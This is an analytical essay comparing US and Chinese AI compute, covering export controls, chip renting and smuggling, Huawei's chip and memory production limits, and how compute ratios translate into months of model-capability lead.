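Comparing American output with Huawei's alone can give a ratio of about 100 to one. The Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, cites estimates from the Institute for Progress of 6.89 million B300-equivalents for the United States in 2026 and between 62,000 and 160,000 for Huawei, a ratio of between 43 and 111 to one. Huang may have had a comparison like this in mind. As a count of chips in use, a hundred to one is inconsistent with all the estimates above. Huang also had a reason to prefer a large number, because an enormous lead makes further sales to China look harmless.

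Patel's ten-to-one ratio also counted only the chips China can make itself. The ratio is higher on ChinaTalk's figures, at about 18 to one (16 million H100-equivalents against 904,000 made in China). But a Chinese hacking group could use imported or rented chips as easily as Huawei's, so a ratio that leaves them out overstates the American advantage in the scenario Patel described.

The sixteen-to-one ratio comes from the Institute for Progress' October work and causes the most confusion. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* repeats it as a lead in "AI computing power" generally. China has 4.6 million H100-equivalents, so the United States would need about 74 million to have sixteen times as many. The world had bought only about 20 million by the end of 2025, and American output for 2026, at roughly 2.5 H100s per B300, would add about 17 million. Even if the United States had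 kept all of these chips, it would have had about half that number.

The figure of sixteen makes sense as a ratio of training compute, which is how ServerNews and *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), an investor briefing, both describe it. The Institute uses it to estimate how far ahead American models should be. The United States could have sixteen times China's training compute but only six times its total compute if American companies put between two and three times as large a share of their compute into training. Corvino's figures imply that training takes up about 23% of the chips China needs, so the American share would have to be around 60%. That is high, but leading laboratories use a great deal of compute on experiments as well as on the models they release.

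The US company Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese laboratories MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

### Compute in one place

CSIS argues that national totals are the wrong measure because training needs many chips close together. China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to match the Americans. CSIS thought China had access to enough for a training run on the scale of the leading American ones, which then used about 100,000 chips.

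The largest American sites have grown a great deal since then. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate from satellite images that it has only about 7% of the compute of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, a ratio of about 14 to one between the two sites. They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028. An earlier figure from the research organisation RAND, which Tao cites, put the American advantage in high-performance clusters at up to tenfold.

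In November, ChinaTalk estimated that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's total compute but a third of what it could use to train the most advanced models, because rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. That third came to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly what Anthropic alone was using at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative, and it counted every cluster of more than 2,000 chips as large, which is a generous definition.

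This was a change from April, when Zakaria wrote that the delay in sending data abroad probably prevented Chinese companies from using rented chips for large-scale training. A reader objected that the distance shouldn't matter. The reader seems to have been right, because most of the data sent during training moves between chips in the same data centre, not between Malaysia and Beijing. By December, Hindustan Times was describing "sophisticated operations for overseas model training", and the head of Tencent had told analysts that the new restrictions would slow the company's model training.

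The ratios compare as follows, from smallest to largest:

| US to China | Date | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 2025 | Number of AI chips, whatever their speed (CSIS) |
| Under 4 to 1 | End of 2025 | Chips in use, with H20s counted by memory speed (rough calculation) |
| 6 to 1 | End of 2025 | Processing power in use, including China's rented and smuggled chips (16 million after subtracting sales to China and to companies without cloud services, against ChinaTalk's 2.8 million) |
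| 7 to 1 | 2022 to June 2026 | Processing power delivered to each country, leaving out renting (Epoch AI, via Banyan Hill) |
| Up to 10 to 1 | 2025 | High-performance clusters (RAND, via Tao) |
| 14 to 1 | November 2026 | One very large data centre in each country (Cottier and Bye) |
| 16 to 1 | October 2026 | Training compute (Institute for Progress, via ServerNews) |
| 21–49 to 1 | Forecast for 2026 | Compute obtained from one year's production, with no exports to China and no smuggling (Institute for Progress) |
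| 43–111 to 1 | Forecast for 2026 | American output against Huawei's (Institute for Progress, via Hudson Institute) |

The two parts of Patel's argument depend on different rows of this table. His claim that American laboratories reach a dangerous ability first is about training, where the ratios are 14 and 16, more favourable to his case than the ten he cited. His claim about the number of AI hackers is about inference, where the ratio is probably between four and six. A million American agents would then face roughly 170,000 to 250,000 Chinese ones, rather than the 100,000 implied by a ratio of ten.

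## How much of the gap did the controls create?

The United States has about six times as much AI processing power in use as China, but the controls may not be the reason. American technology companies have more money to spend and would probably have bought more chips anyway. The effect of the controls is the difference between today's ratio and the ratio without them, so any claim about it depends on an estimate of how much compute China would have if Washington had never imposed them.

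### If Nvidia could sell freely

The closest thing to such an estimate is in the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), which argues against selling China the B30A, a chip with about half the performance of Nvidia's best Blackwell at about half the price. The paper calculates how much new compute each country would acquire in 2026 under nine scenarios.

The paper expects American designers to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in the year and Chinese designers to produce 167,000. Buyers in the United States take three quarters of the American chips that China doesn't get. If China gets nothing from abroad, the United States adds about 5.17 million and China adds 167,000, a ratio of 31 to one. The other scenarios give China progressively larger shares of the American chips.

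| What China obtains in 2026 | US advantage in new compute |
|---|---|
| No American chips | 31 to 1 |
| Smuggled chips only, 4% of American output | 11.2–11.7 to 1 |
| 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 3.3–4.0 to 1 |
| 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.7–2.4 to 1 |
| Large purchases from all American designers | From 1.6 to 1 down to a small Chinese lead |

The lower figure in each row applies if the factories are already full, so every chip made for China means one fewer for other buyers. In a later analysis, the Institute for Progress estimated that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s if memory supply can't grow.

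The 26% row is the closest to a world without controls, because 26% was China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the first chip controls in 2022. In that case, Chinese companies would get about 1.1 million B300-equivalents from Nvidia on top of the 167,000 made in China, and the American advantage would be about four to one.

In December 2025 the Institute for Progress repeated the exercise for the H200. It estimated that unlimited sales would cut the American compute advantage from 21–49 times to 1.3–4.0 times if everyone uses 8-bit arithmetic, or to 2.1–6.7 times if American companies make full use of 4-bit arithmetic. The paper assumes that Chinese buyers would spend about the same as in the Blackwell scenarios but get only 70% as much training compute per dollar. The 50% cap in the January 2026 rule makes actual policy much tighter than unlimited sales.

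The figure of four to one may be too low or too high. The 26% share dates from before the AI boom. American spending has grown enormously since then, so China's share might have fallen even without controls, which would make the ratio higher than four. But every scenario also fixes Chinese production at 167,000, a low number that the Institute itself attributes to the controls on chipmaking machines. If Chinese factories could buy any machine they liked, the ratio would be lower.

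The same method gives a rough answer for chips in use. A 26% share of Nvidia's sales is about 16% of all American designers' sales. The world bought about 20 million H100-equivalents from the main designers between 2022 and 2025. At that share, China would have about 3.2 million of them, plus the 0.9 million its own companies made. With 16 million in the United States, the ratio would also be about four to one. The controls would then have raised the ratio from four to six.

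### What smuggling and renting took back

That difference is disappointingly small for a policy meant to deny China advanced chips, and smuggling and renting explain much of the shortfall. More than half of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counted for China in April were smuggled or rented. Without them, China would have had about 1.4 million, and the ratio of compute in use would have been about 12 to one. On these figures, the controls raised the ratio by about half, but would have tripled it if China had been unable to smuggle or rent chips.

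Even the supply of chips that count as Chinese-made depended partly on getting around the controls. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), TSMC made about 3 million processors for Huawei after a Chinese front company placed the orders. Together, those processors provide as much compute as about a million H100s. The early rules also limited the quality of China's imports more than their number. Chinese buyers legally received about a million Nvidia chips in 2024, most of them versions weakened to stay under the limits, according to Epoch AI.

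Renting gave Chinese laboratories the best chips as well as more of them. An analyst in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* recalls the White House saying that Moonshot, a Beijing laboratory, trained its Kimi K3 model on Blackwell servers in Thailand. ChinaTalk reports that Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. The laboratories could only have rented or smuggled those chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) counted more than $21 billion of investment by large cloud companies in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and says that Chinese customers had reserved much of the compute for five to seven years.

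### Could money explain the gap?

Chinese companies might have fewer chips because they can afford fewer. According to Heffernan, Goldman Sachs projected that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, about 7.5 times the roughly $102 billion projected for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. If a dollar bought the same amount of compute in both countries, the difference in spending alone would produce a compute ratio at least as large as the actual one.

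The gap is wider between specialised AI companies. China's six leading ones together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. Business Standard's *Two more Chinese AI players prepare for IPOs* reports that two of them, Zhipu and MiniMax, together spent about $1.6 billion over three years, nearly half of it on renting compute for training. According to Fortune (2026), Chinese companies face tighter capital and a smaller domestic profit pool as well as limited access to chips.

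But the spending figures are partly a result of the controls. Alibaba can't spend money on chips that companies aren't allowed to sell to it, and a laboratory without enough chips to serve more customers can't increase its revenue from them. Some of the American spending pays for data centres that Chinese customers use. Without the controls, the spending ratio would therefore probably be lower than 7.5, though it's hard to tell by how much.

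The controls also reduce how much computing power Chinese laboratories get for each dollar. The Institute for Progress estimates that a Chinese laboratory using H200s would pay about 50% more to match an American training cluster. The penalty is larger with Huawei's chips. The B30A would have offered 2.9 times as much processing power per dollar as Huawei's Ascend 910C.

Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. At the $40,000 or more that each chip reportedly cost in 2025, the orders would cost at least $80 billion, about four fifths of what the four Chinese giants were expected to invest in all of 2026. Buyers probably would not have paid for all of them, so although the orders are good evidence that companies wanted many more chips than they could get, they are a poor guide to how many companies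 would have bought.

Money therefore seems to explain a large part of the six-to-one ratio, and possibly most of it. It can't explain the ratio of 21 or more that the Institute calculates for a China without foreign chips, because $102 billion would buy far more chips than Chinese factories can make.

Beijing's own policy is another cause of the gap. Hindustan Times reports that China has in effect blocked imports of the H200, and a large number of the chips are said to be sitting in Hong Kong. Beijing might not have blocked them if the American controls hadn't shown how risky it was to depend on Nvidia.

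### Signs of scarcity

If the controls matter, some Chinese companies with the money and customers for more chips should be unable to get them. ByteDance and Alibaba are the best examples. They applied for 1.12 million H200s for sites in South-East Asia, which would have added roughly as much compute as everything China rents, according to ChinaTalk. Applying is easy and the two might not have bought every chip, but BIS, not a lack of money, stopped them.

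Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said that the company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years, according to Hindustan Times. He might be using the shortage to excuse slow progress, though that would be an awkward excuse to give investors. Alibaba can also use money from its other businesses to buy chips, so lack of money is a less likely explanation for the shortage than it would be at a start-up.

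The timing of one episode in 2025 is also consistent with the controls causing a shortage. In July, three months after the US government stopped sales of the H20, Moonshot released Kimi K2, and within days it was apologising for slow service. DeepSeek reportedly postponed a model to avoid the same problem. Mint noted that the best-funded Chinese laboratories were still starting training runs of a similar size to Western ones, and that the shortage mainly affected inference. Losing the H20, which was designed for inference, would have that effect. However, a popular launch can overwhelm any company, and Alibaba, which has its own large cloud business, had the infrastructure to keep its models working. The slow service is therefore stronger evidence of a shortage at Moonshot than of one across China.

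Chinese labs had similar problems in 2026. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions soon after releasing Kimi K3 in July, and in October it apologised for limiting how much customers could use an update. Since mid-November DeepSeek has restricted the length of documents its chatbot will read because it is moving compute to training, according to people familiar with the matter cited in a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said that research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly because of a lack of compute.

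RAND argues convincingly that the chip shortage could have been serious, though some people doubt it because Chinese laboratories kept releasing strong models throughout. A laboratory that is short of chips can still put most of them into one training run, but its customers and other experiments then have to wait.

This evidence shows that a lack of compute limits Chinese companies, but not how much more compute they would have without the controls, because a shortage looks much the same whether a company is missing a tenth of the chips it wants or nine tenths.

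### Months of compute delay

ChinaTalk has tried to measure the effect of one control, the November 2026 rule on renting, in "months of compute delay". This is how much later Chinese companies reach a given amount of compute than they would have without the rule. For example, if they would have had 3 million H100-equivalents in large clusters by January 2028 but the rule delays this until May, the delay is four months. The model counts both rented chips and chips in China, but only in clusters of more than 2,000 chips.

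For every ten percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule stops, the model gives a delay of just over a month by the end of 2028. A simple calculation shows why the delay is about that long. The Institute for Progress's forecast from before the rule implies that China's total compute would have grown about 5% a month. Rented chips, now about a third of what China can use for advanced training, were growing faster than the rest. If they had reached half by the end of 2028, stopping a tenth of the renting would have removed 5% of the total, or about one month's growth.

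On ChinaTalk's figures, stopping half the renting would therefore delay China by five to six months, and stopping all of it by most of a year. The share the rule stops is the largest unknown and accounts for about half the spread in the results. It depends on how much renting the rule covers, how many licences BIS grants and how much renting continues without a licence. For example, if the rule covers 90% of the renting, BIS refuses licences for 80% of that, and a quarter of what it refuses continues anyway, the rule stops 54% and the delay is about six months. If BIS instead reads the exemption for recommender systems so generously that the rule covers only half the renting, the delay falls to just over three months.

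Leaks are the hardest part to predict. A New York Times investigation cited by ChinaTalk found that the American arm of the server maker Inspur had sent more than $5 billion of US technology to data centres. A consultant told Hindustan Times that middlemen may be able to rent chips in Japan or Kazakhstan. Moonshot has been looking for compute in Europe.

The delay also applies only to compute. ChinaTalk expects a narrower gap between the models themselves, since Chinese laboratories can copy methods, train on American models' answers or steal the models. The six months of "AI lead" in its article's title are better read as a six-month lead in compute.

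Early signs suggest that companies are taking the rule seriously. Data centres in Asia now have spare capacity, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four South-East Asian countries, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. But some of the pressure came before the rule. In early November, Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials raised concerns.

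A Reuters report in The Business Times also describes delays to two Chinese models, but neither delay is yet good evidence of the rule's effect. Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can hardly have caused the delay, and one source partly blamed American companies' defences against distillation. The same source thought the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Lin that the defences slow updates first because they affect the later stages of training, while the loss of rented compute affects the large initial training runs behind new flagship models.

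Moonshot's case is more closely tied to chips, because the company rents the compute it trains on and prefers foreign providers. According to one anonymous source, it expects the usual six months between major releases to become 12 or more if it loses all of its overseas compute, which could delay Kimi K4 until about the middle of 2027. Moonshot's last three major releases came in July, January and July, so Kimi K4 would normally appear in January 2027. Some of the data centres that already rent to Chinese companies have until 17 February to get a licence, so a release on schedule would be weak evidence that the rule had failed.

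## Could China close the gap with its own chips?

If Moonshot and its rivals lost their rented chips, they couldn't yet buy enough at home to replace them. In September 2026 Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said the company did not have "enough capacity to even satisfy the demand in China", according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* in Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI compute that Chinese chip designers produce, so its output is a fair guide to the country's.

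### What limits production

Chip factories use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers. The most advanced factories use extreme-ultraviolet light, whose wavelength is short enough to print very fine lines in one exposure. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines, doesn't ship them to China. SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that Huawei relies on, has to expose the finest layers several times with older machines, which is slower, more expensive and more prone to error.

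The industry names each generation of chipmaking after a length in nanometres, and a smaller number means more transistors fit on a chip. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at the equivalent of 5 to 7 nanometres until at least the end of the decade. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

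Many of the chips SMIC makes don't work. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that SMIC's yield (the share of chips that are usable) was 26% for the 7-nanometre generation, against 90% at TSMC. Larger chips have lower yields because they are more likely to contain a defect, and one defect can ruin the whole chip. In an example from Epoch AI, a defect rate that gives a 137-square-millimetre phone chip a yield of 70% would give an 800-square-millimetre chip a yield of 12%.

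Huawei seems to have designed its newest chip, the Ascend 950, around this problem. The Ascend 910C contains two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, many of which came from TSMC. The 950 depends much more on SMIC, and Huawei shrank the pieces to about 400 square millimetres. On the figures in Epoch AI's example, the smaller size would raise the yield from about 18% to 35%. It also leaves less silicon for computation, which is probably one reason the 950 has only half of an H100's processing power, while the 910C has about three quarters.

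At the moment the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei even more. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of it before the American controls of December 2024 took effect, but Epoch AI expects them to use up the last of it in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce its own. Epoch AI worked out how many chips Huawei could make in 2026 from each supply of memory:

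| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that isn't HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

That makes 1.5 million chips, of which only 16% use Chinese HBM. Huawei sells the 950PR for the stage of inference in which a model reads its input, because that stage takes a lot of calculation but strains memory less than writing the answer does.

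### The forecasts

The 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in the same year, so Huawei's output would be just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of the uncertainty range. Huawei's output would still be nearly as much as all the Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's April count, and about twice what the Institute for Progress had assumed for all Chinese designers combined.

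Epoch AI also estimated how many AI chips Huawei could make if it had to depend on HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC. It assumed that CXMT would be starting 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, and that Huawei would get about three quarters of the output at first and 65% later. Huawei would then make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, when Nvidia's output would be close to 100 million. The often-repeated figure of 1% comes from this comparison.

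That figure leaves out chips like the 950PR, which don't need HBM. In 2026 Huawei's 750,000 950PRs would provide about 380,000 H100-equivalents, and the 950DTs with Chinese HBM another 120,000. Together they come to about 2% of Nvidia's output, compared with 0.5% for the 950DTs alone. Huawei may well be planning to keep using slower memory, because the 960PR, due in the third quarter of 2027, has only a quarter of the memory speed of its sister chip, the 960DT. Epoch AI, however, sees no sign of this in Huawei's plans. The 1% therefore probably underestimates everything Huawei could make from Chinese parts, though the gap would still be enormous after correcting it.

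Huawei's output looks stronger when measured by memory speed, which is the better guide to inference. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output on that measure would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

Smuggling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would narrow the gap only slightly. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

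Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips will remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should be the first Huawei chip to come close to the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. Huawei plans to double performance with each generation, but SMIC's next process will fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area. Most of the improvement therefore has to come from putting more silicon into each package, but a single fault in a larger package wastes more good parts.

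McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, reached similar numbers in December 2025. He estimated that Huawei would produce 5% as much compute as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures come from a deliberately generous case in which Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, though people often quote them as his forecast. His median case assumes half as many chips each year and puts Huawei at under 3%, falling to 1% by 2027.

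The generous case turned out to be about right for 2025. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips that year, and the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 805,000. That was twice the highest public estimate McGuire had found and four times the US Commerce Department's. Analysts had underestimated how far Huawei could get with TSMC's silicon and foreign memory, and they may underestimate it again if smuggling grows. But even in the generous case, Huawei's share falls because Nvidia's output grows faster.

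### Trading energy for chips

Huang replied that China can make up for weak chips with cheap power. Huawei's Horinger data centre is a good place to test that claim. Cottier and Bye estimated how much power its servers could use from how much heat the rooftop cooling equipment could remove. They then assumed that each building was filled with the chips Huawei had been selling four months before it opened. This gave an estimate of about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

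Electricity doesn't seem to be limiting Horinger. The four finished buildings can cool about 286 megawatts of servers, while the three in operation use about 170, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). The next building, due in early 2028, will add 135 megawatts but only 37,000 H100-equivalents. It will therefore need about 1.7 times as much power per H100-equivalent as the buildings already running, which a company short of electricity would be unlikely to plan.

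Within a single data centre, Huawei can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910Cs, five times as many chips as Nvidia puts in a comparable system. Each has about a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell, but according to SemiAnalysis the whole system has almost twice the computing power of Nvidia's. It also uses about four times as much electricity, as Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports, but in parts of China electricity costs only $56 per megawatt-hour. Each chip at Horinger uses about 1.5 kilowatts, which would cost about $740 a year at that price. Epoch AI puts the price of a 950DT at around $20,000, so the cost of electricity should matter little to a buyer who can get the chips.

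China can also build data centers quickly and cheaply. The energy company Envision finished the first 120 megawatts of a campus in Inner Mongolia in under a year, at about a fifth of the cost of comparable American projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*.

For China as a whole, the argument fails because it assumes that the extra chips exist. To match the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia will ship in 2026, Huawei would have to make about 46 million Ascend 950s, but it will make only about 1.5 million chips of all kinds. At 1.5 kilowatts each, 46 million chips would also need nearly 70 gigawatts of electricity, while *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the capacity of all China's data centres at just over 24 gigawatts.

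Huang told Patel that China makes 60% of the world's "mainstream" chips. ChinaTalk's *Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that such a figure would include the chips in cars and washing machines, which are no use for running a language model.

Liao makes a better defence of Huang in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment*, arguing that analysts should compare whole systems instead of single chips. Epoch AI agrees that Huawei is most competitive in large systems, and Huawei planned to ship one with 8,192 chips by the end of 2026. In a system that size, data travelling between distant chips shares crowded connections, so performance depends heavily on the software. Good networking helps Huawei use more of each chip's computing power, but it can't make up for chips that SMIC and CXMT haven't produced.

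### Do the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

Huang and Mueller both argue that the controls are helping to create the rival they are supposed to hold back. Their argument is most persuasive about software. Nvidia's software is good partly because leading laboratories have spent years using it heavily and reporting what breaks. Huawei's software can only improve this way if good laboratories use it, and few would choose to while they could buy Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, so it went back to Nvidia. If it could have bought unlimited Nvidia chips, it might never have tried Ascend again.

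DeepSeek now plans to train its V5 model on Ascend chips, according to a Chinese report cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, reports that training is planned for next year. On 1 December DeepSeek published the software it uses to run a model for its customers on Ascend 950s, so other Chinese companies can build on it instead of starting from scratch. Analysts praised the release in Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. Their praise may be biased because Global Times is a state newspaper, but the software already handles a great deal of real traffic.

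Huawei has little trouble finding buyers. Heffernan cites a Reuters report that Chinese regulators have told new data centres with state funding to use only domestic chips. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Inc. Russia reports that Huawei has raised the chip's price by 60%, which gives the company more money for research.

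Supply is improving too. Huawei has brought forward the more powerful Ascend 960DT by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027. CXMT has begun making small amounts of HBM3E, the type of memory in Nvidia's H200, according to Heffernan. Huawei also plans to get around its lack of extreme-ultraviolet machines by stacking two or more layers of circuits. American controls don't cover most of the tools for joining the layers.

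The early release of the 960DT will not raise Huawei's total processing power if memory is what limits its production. The chip has twice the processing power of the 950DT, but its 288 gigabytes of memory are twice as much as in the full version of the 950DT and three times as much as in the version Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship in 2026. With the same supply of memory, Huawei could make only half or a third as many of the new chips. A week after Huawei announced the new date, Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, still put its output at about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

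Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing wanted its own chips long before 2022. It set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014 and made chips a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan a year later. Huawei released the first version of its AI chip software in 2018, before the United States restricted trade with the company. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) notes that the controls correlate with faster chip production in China, but the AI boom would have increased production anyway.

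Beijing has also kept American chips out when it could have bought them. McGuire wrote in December 2025 that its refusal of Nvidia's H20 was almost certainly a ploy to get better chips. Washington then approved the much faster H200, and Beijing in effect blocked that too, which looks more like protection for Huawei than bargaining. Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre* reports that Xu said Huawei couldn't accept a future in which others decided whether to sell chips to China. A new American licence wouldn't remove that worry, because Washington could withdraw the licence.

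The reply seems right about Beijing's intentions, but it doesn't fully answer the point about software. Chinese laboratories preferred Nvidia whatever their government wanted, and the shortage of Nvidia chips has pushed them towards Huawei. For now this can't increase Huawei's output much, because the company already sells everything it can make. Selling more Nvidia chips to China would mostly meet demand that Huawei can't. The disadvantage of the controls would come later, perhaps around 2030, if China has plenty of memory by then and its best engineers have spent several years using Huawei's software.

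### What would prove the forecasts wrong

McGuire's forecast is the first that could be proven wrong. If Huawei produces at least 5% as much compute as Nvidia in 2027, even his generous case will have been far too low.

Epoch AI estimates that in 2028, even at the extremes of its uncertainty, Nvidia will produce more than 20 times as much compute as Huawei could using only Chinese HBM. The estimate would be wrong if Huawei passed 5% of Nvidia's output that year without foreign HBM, which would mean making about 5 million H100-equivalents instead of 1 million. That would probably require CXMT to expand several times faster than Epoch AI assumes, or Nvidia to produce far less than expected. An Ascend chip as fast as the B200 before late 2028 would contradict the forecast that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind.

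In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, China's HBM production grows eighteenfold in four years. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, at most 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. To exceed that, China would probably need its own extreme-ultraviolet machine in mass production, or large numbers of Ascend chips with stacked circuits. Huawei doesn't plan to introduce stacked circuits until 2030.

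If DeepSeek manages to train V5 on Ascend chips in 2027, that would remove one of the main reasons Chinese laboratories have preferred Nvidia. It would not make either forecast wrong, because both are about how much compute Huawei can make.

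## How many months of model capability does the ratio buy?

Chips help a country's hackers only through the models that run on them. Patel's argument therefore requires a way to convert a compute ratio into a capability lead, the number of months between an American model reaching a level of ability and a Chinese model matching it. That lead depends on both the ratio and how fast the best models are improving.

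### Converting a ratio into months

Laboratories improve their models by using more chips and by finding methods that get more out of each one. Researchers combine the two as effective compute, which is the processing power a laboratory would have needed to get the same result with older methods. Suppose that the effective compute behind the best American model grows by a factor of G every year, and that a Chinese laboratory knows all the same methods but has only 1/R of the chips. It can build today what the Americans could build when their effective compute was R times smaller. If that was L years ago, then

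G^L = R, and so L = ln R / ln G

where ln is the natural logarithm. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the ratio adds the same number of months. Going from 2 to one to 4 to one buys as much time as going from 50 to 100.

ChinaTalk reports that the Institute for Progress estimated that a ratio of 16 to one should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. That implies a G of about 13, so each doubling of the ratio adds a little over three months. If G were 5, the same ratio would give a lead of about 21 months.

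| Compute ratio | Lead if G is 13 | Lead if G is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | 10 months |
| 6 to 1 | 8 months | 13 months |
| 10 to 1 | 11 months | 17 months |
| 16 to 1 | 13 months | 21 months |
| 100 to 1 | 22 months | 34 months |

Either column could describe the same industry, depending on how quickly Chinese laboratories learn American methods. Suppose American laboratories increase their compute fivefold every year and better methods multiply its effect by 2.6. If Chinese laboratories learn every method immediately, G is 13 (5 × 2.6). But if they learn each method only when they match the American models that first used it, new methods don't help them catch up faster, so the lead depends only on the growth in compute and lasts 21 months. In this example, perfect secrecy about methods would lengthen the lead by about eight months.

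The Institute's method seems to have the same logarithmic form. The Institute started from how abilities had grown with compute in the past, then separately estimated that Chinese laboratories win back about half of the 13 months through distillation (training on the outputs of stronger models). 80,000 Hours compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. This matches the formula, because four times the chips would cut the ratio from 16 to 4, and a ratio of 4 gives half the lead of a ratio of 16.

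Another report by the Institute for Progress, or IFP, implies a longer lead for the same ratio. It puts the compute ratio at about ten and the current lead at about eight months, and cites an American industry estimate that stopping distillation would add seven months. The lead would then be 15 months at a ratio of ten, which implies a G of about 6 and a lead of 18 months at a ratio of 16. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post from November 2025, estimates that a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years, which implies a G between 3 and 10. By these figures, 13 months is a low estimate for a ratio of 16.

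The controls may account for only a small part of the lead. By a rough estimate, they raised the ratio of chips in use from four to six. If the ratio of training compute rose in the same proportion, the controls added about two months with G at 13 and three with G at 5. If China had been unable to smuggle or rent chips, the ratio would have been about 12, and the controls would have added five to eight months.

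American companies have been taking a growing share of each year's chips, but all of these numbers are calculated as if the ratio had been steady for a long time. A new model reflects the chips its makers had several months earlier, so the chips bought in 2026 will probably affect the lead mostly in 2027.

### What tests of the models show

Measured leads are, on average, much shorter than 13 months. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests. It estimates each test's difficulty and each AI model's ability by finding the values that best predict the actual scores, so it can compare models that took different tests. On this index, every leading model since 2023 has been American. Up to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

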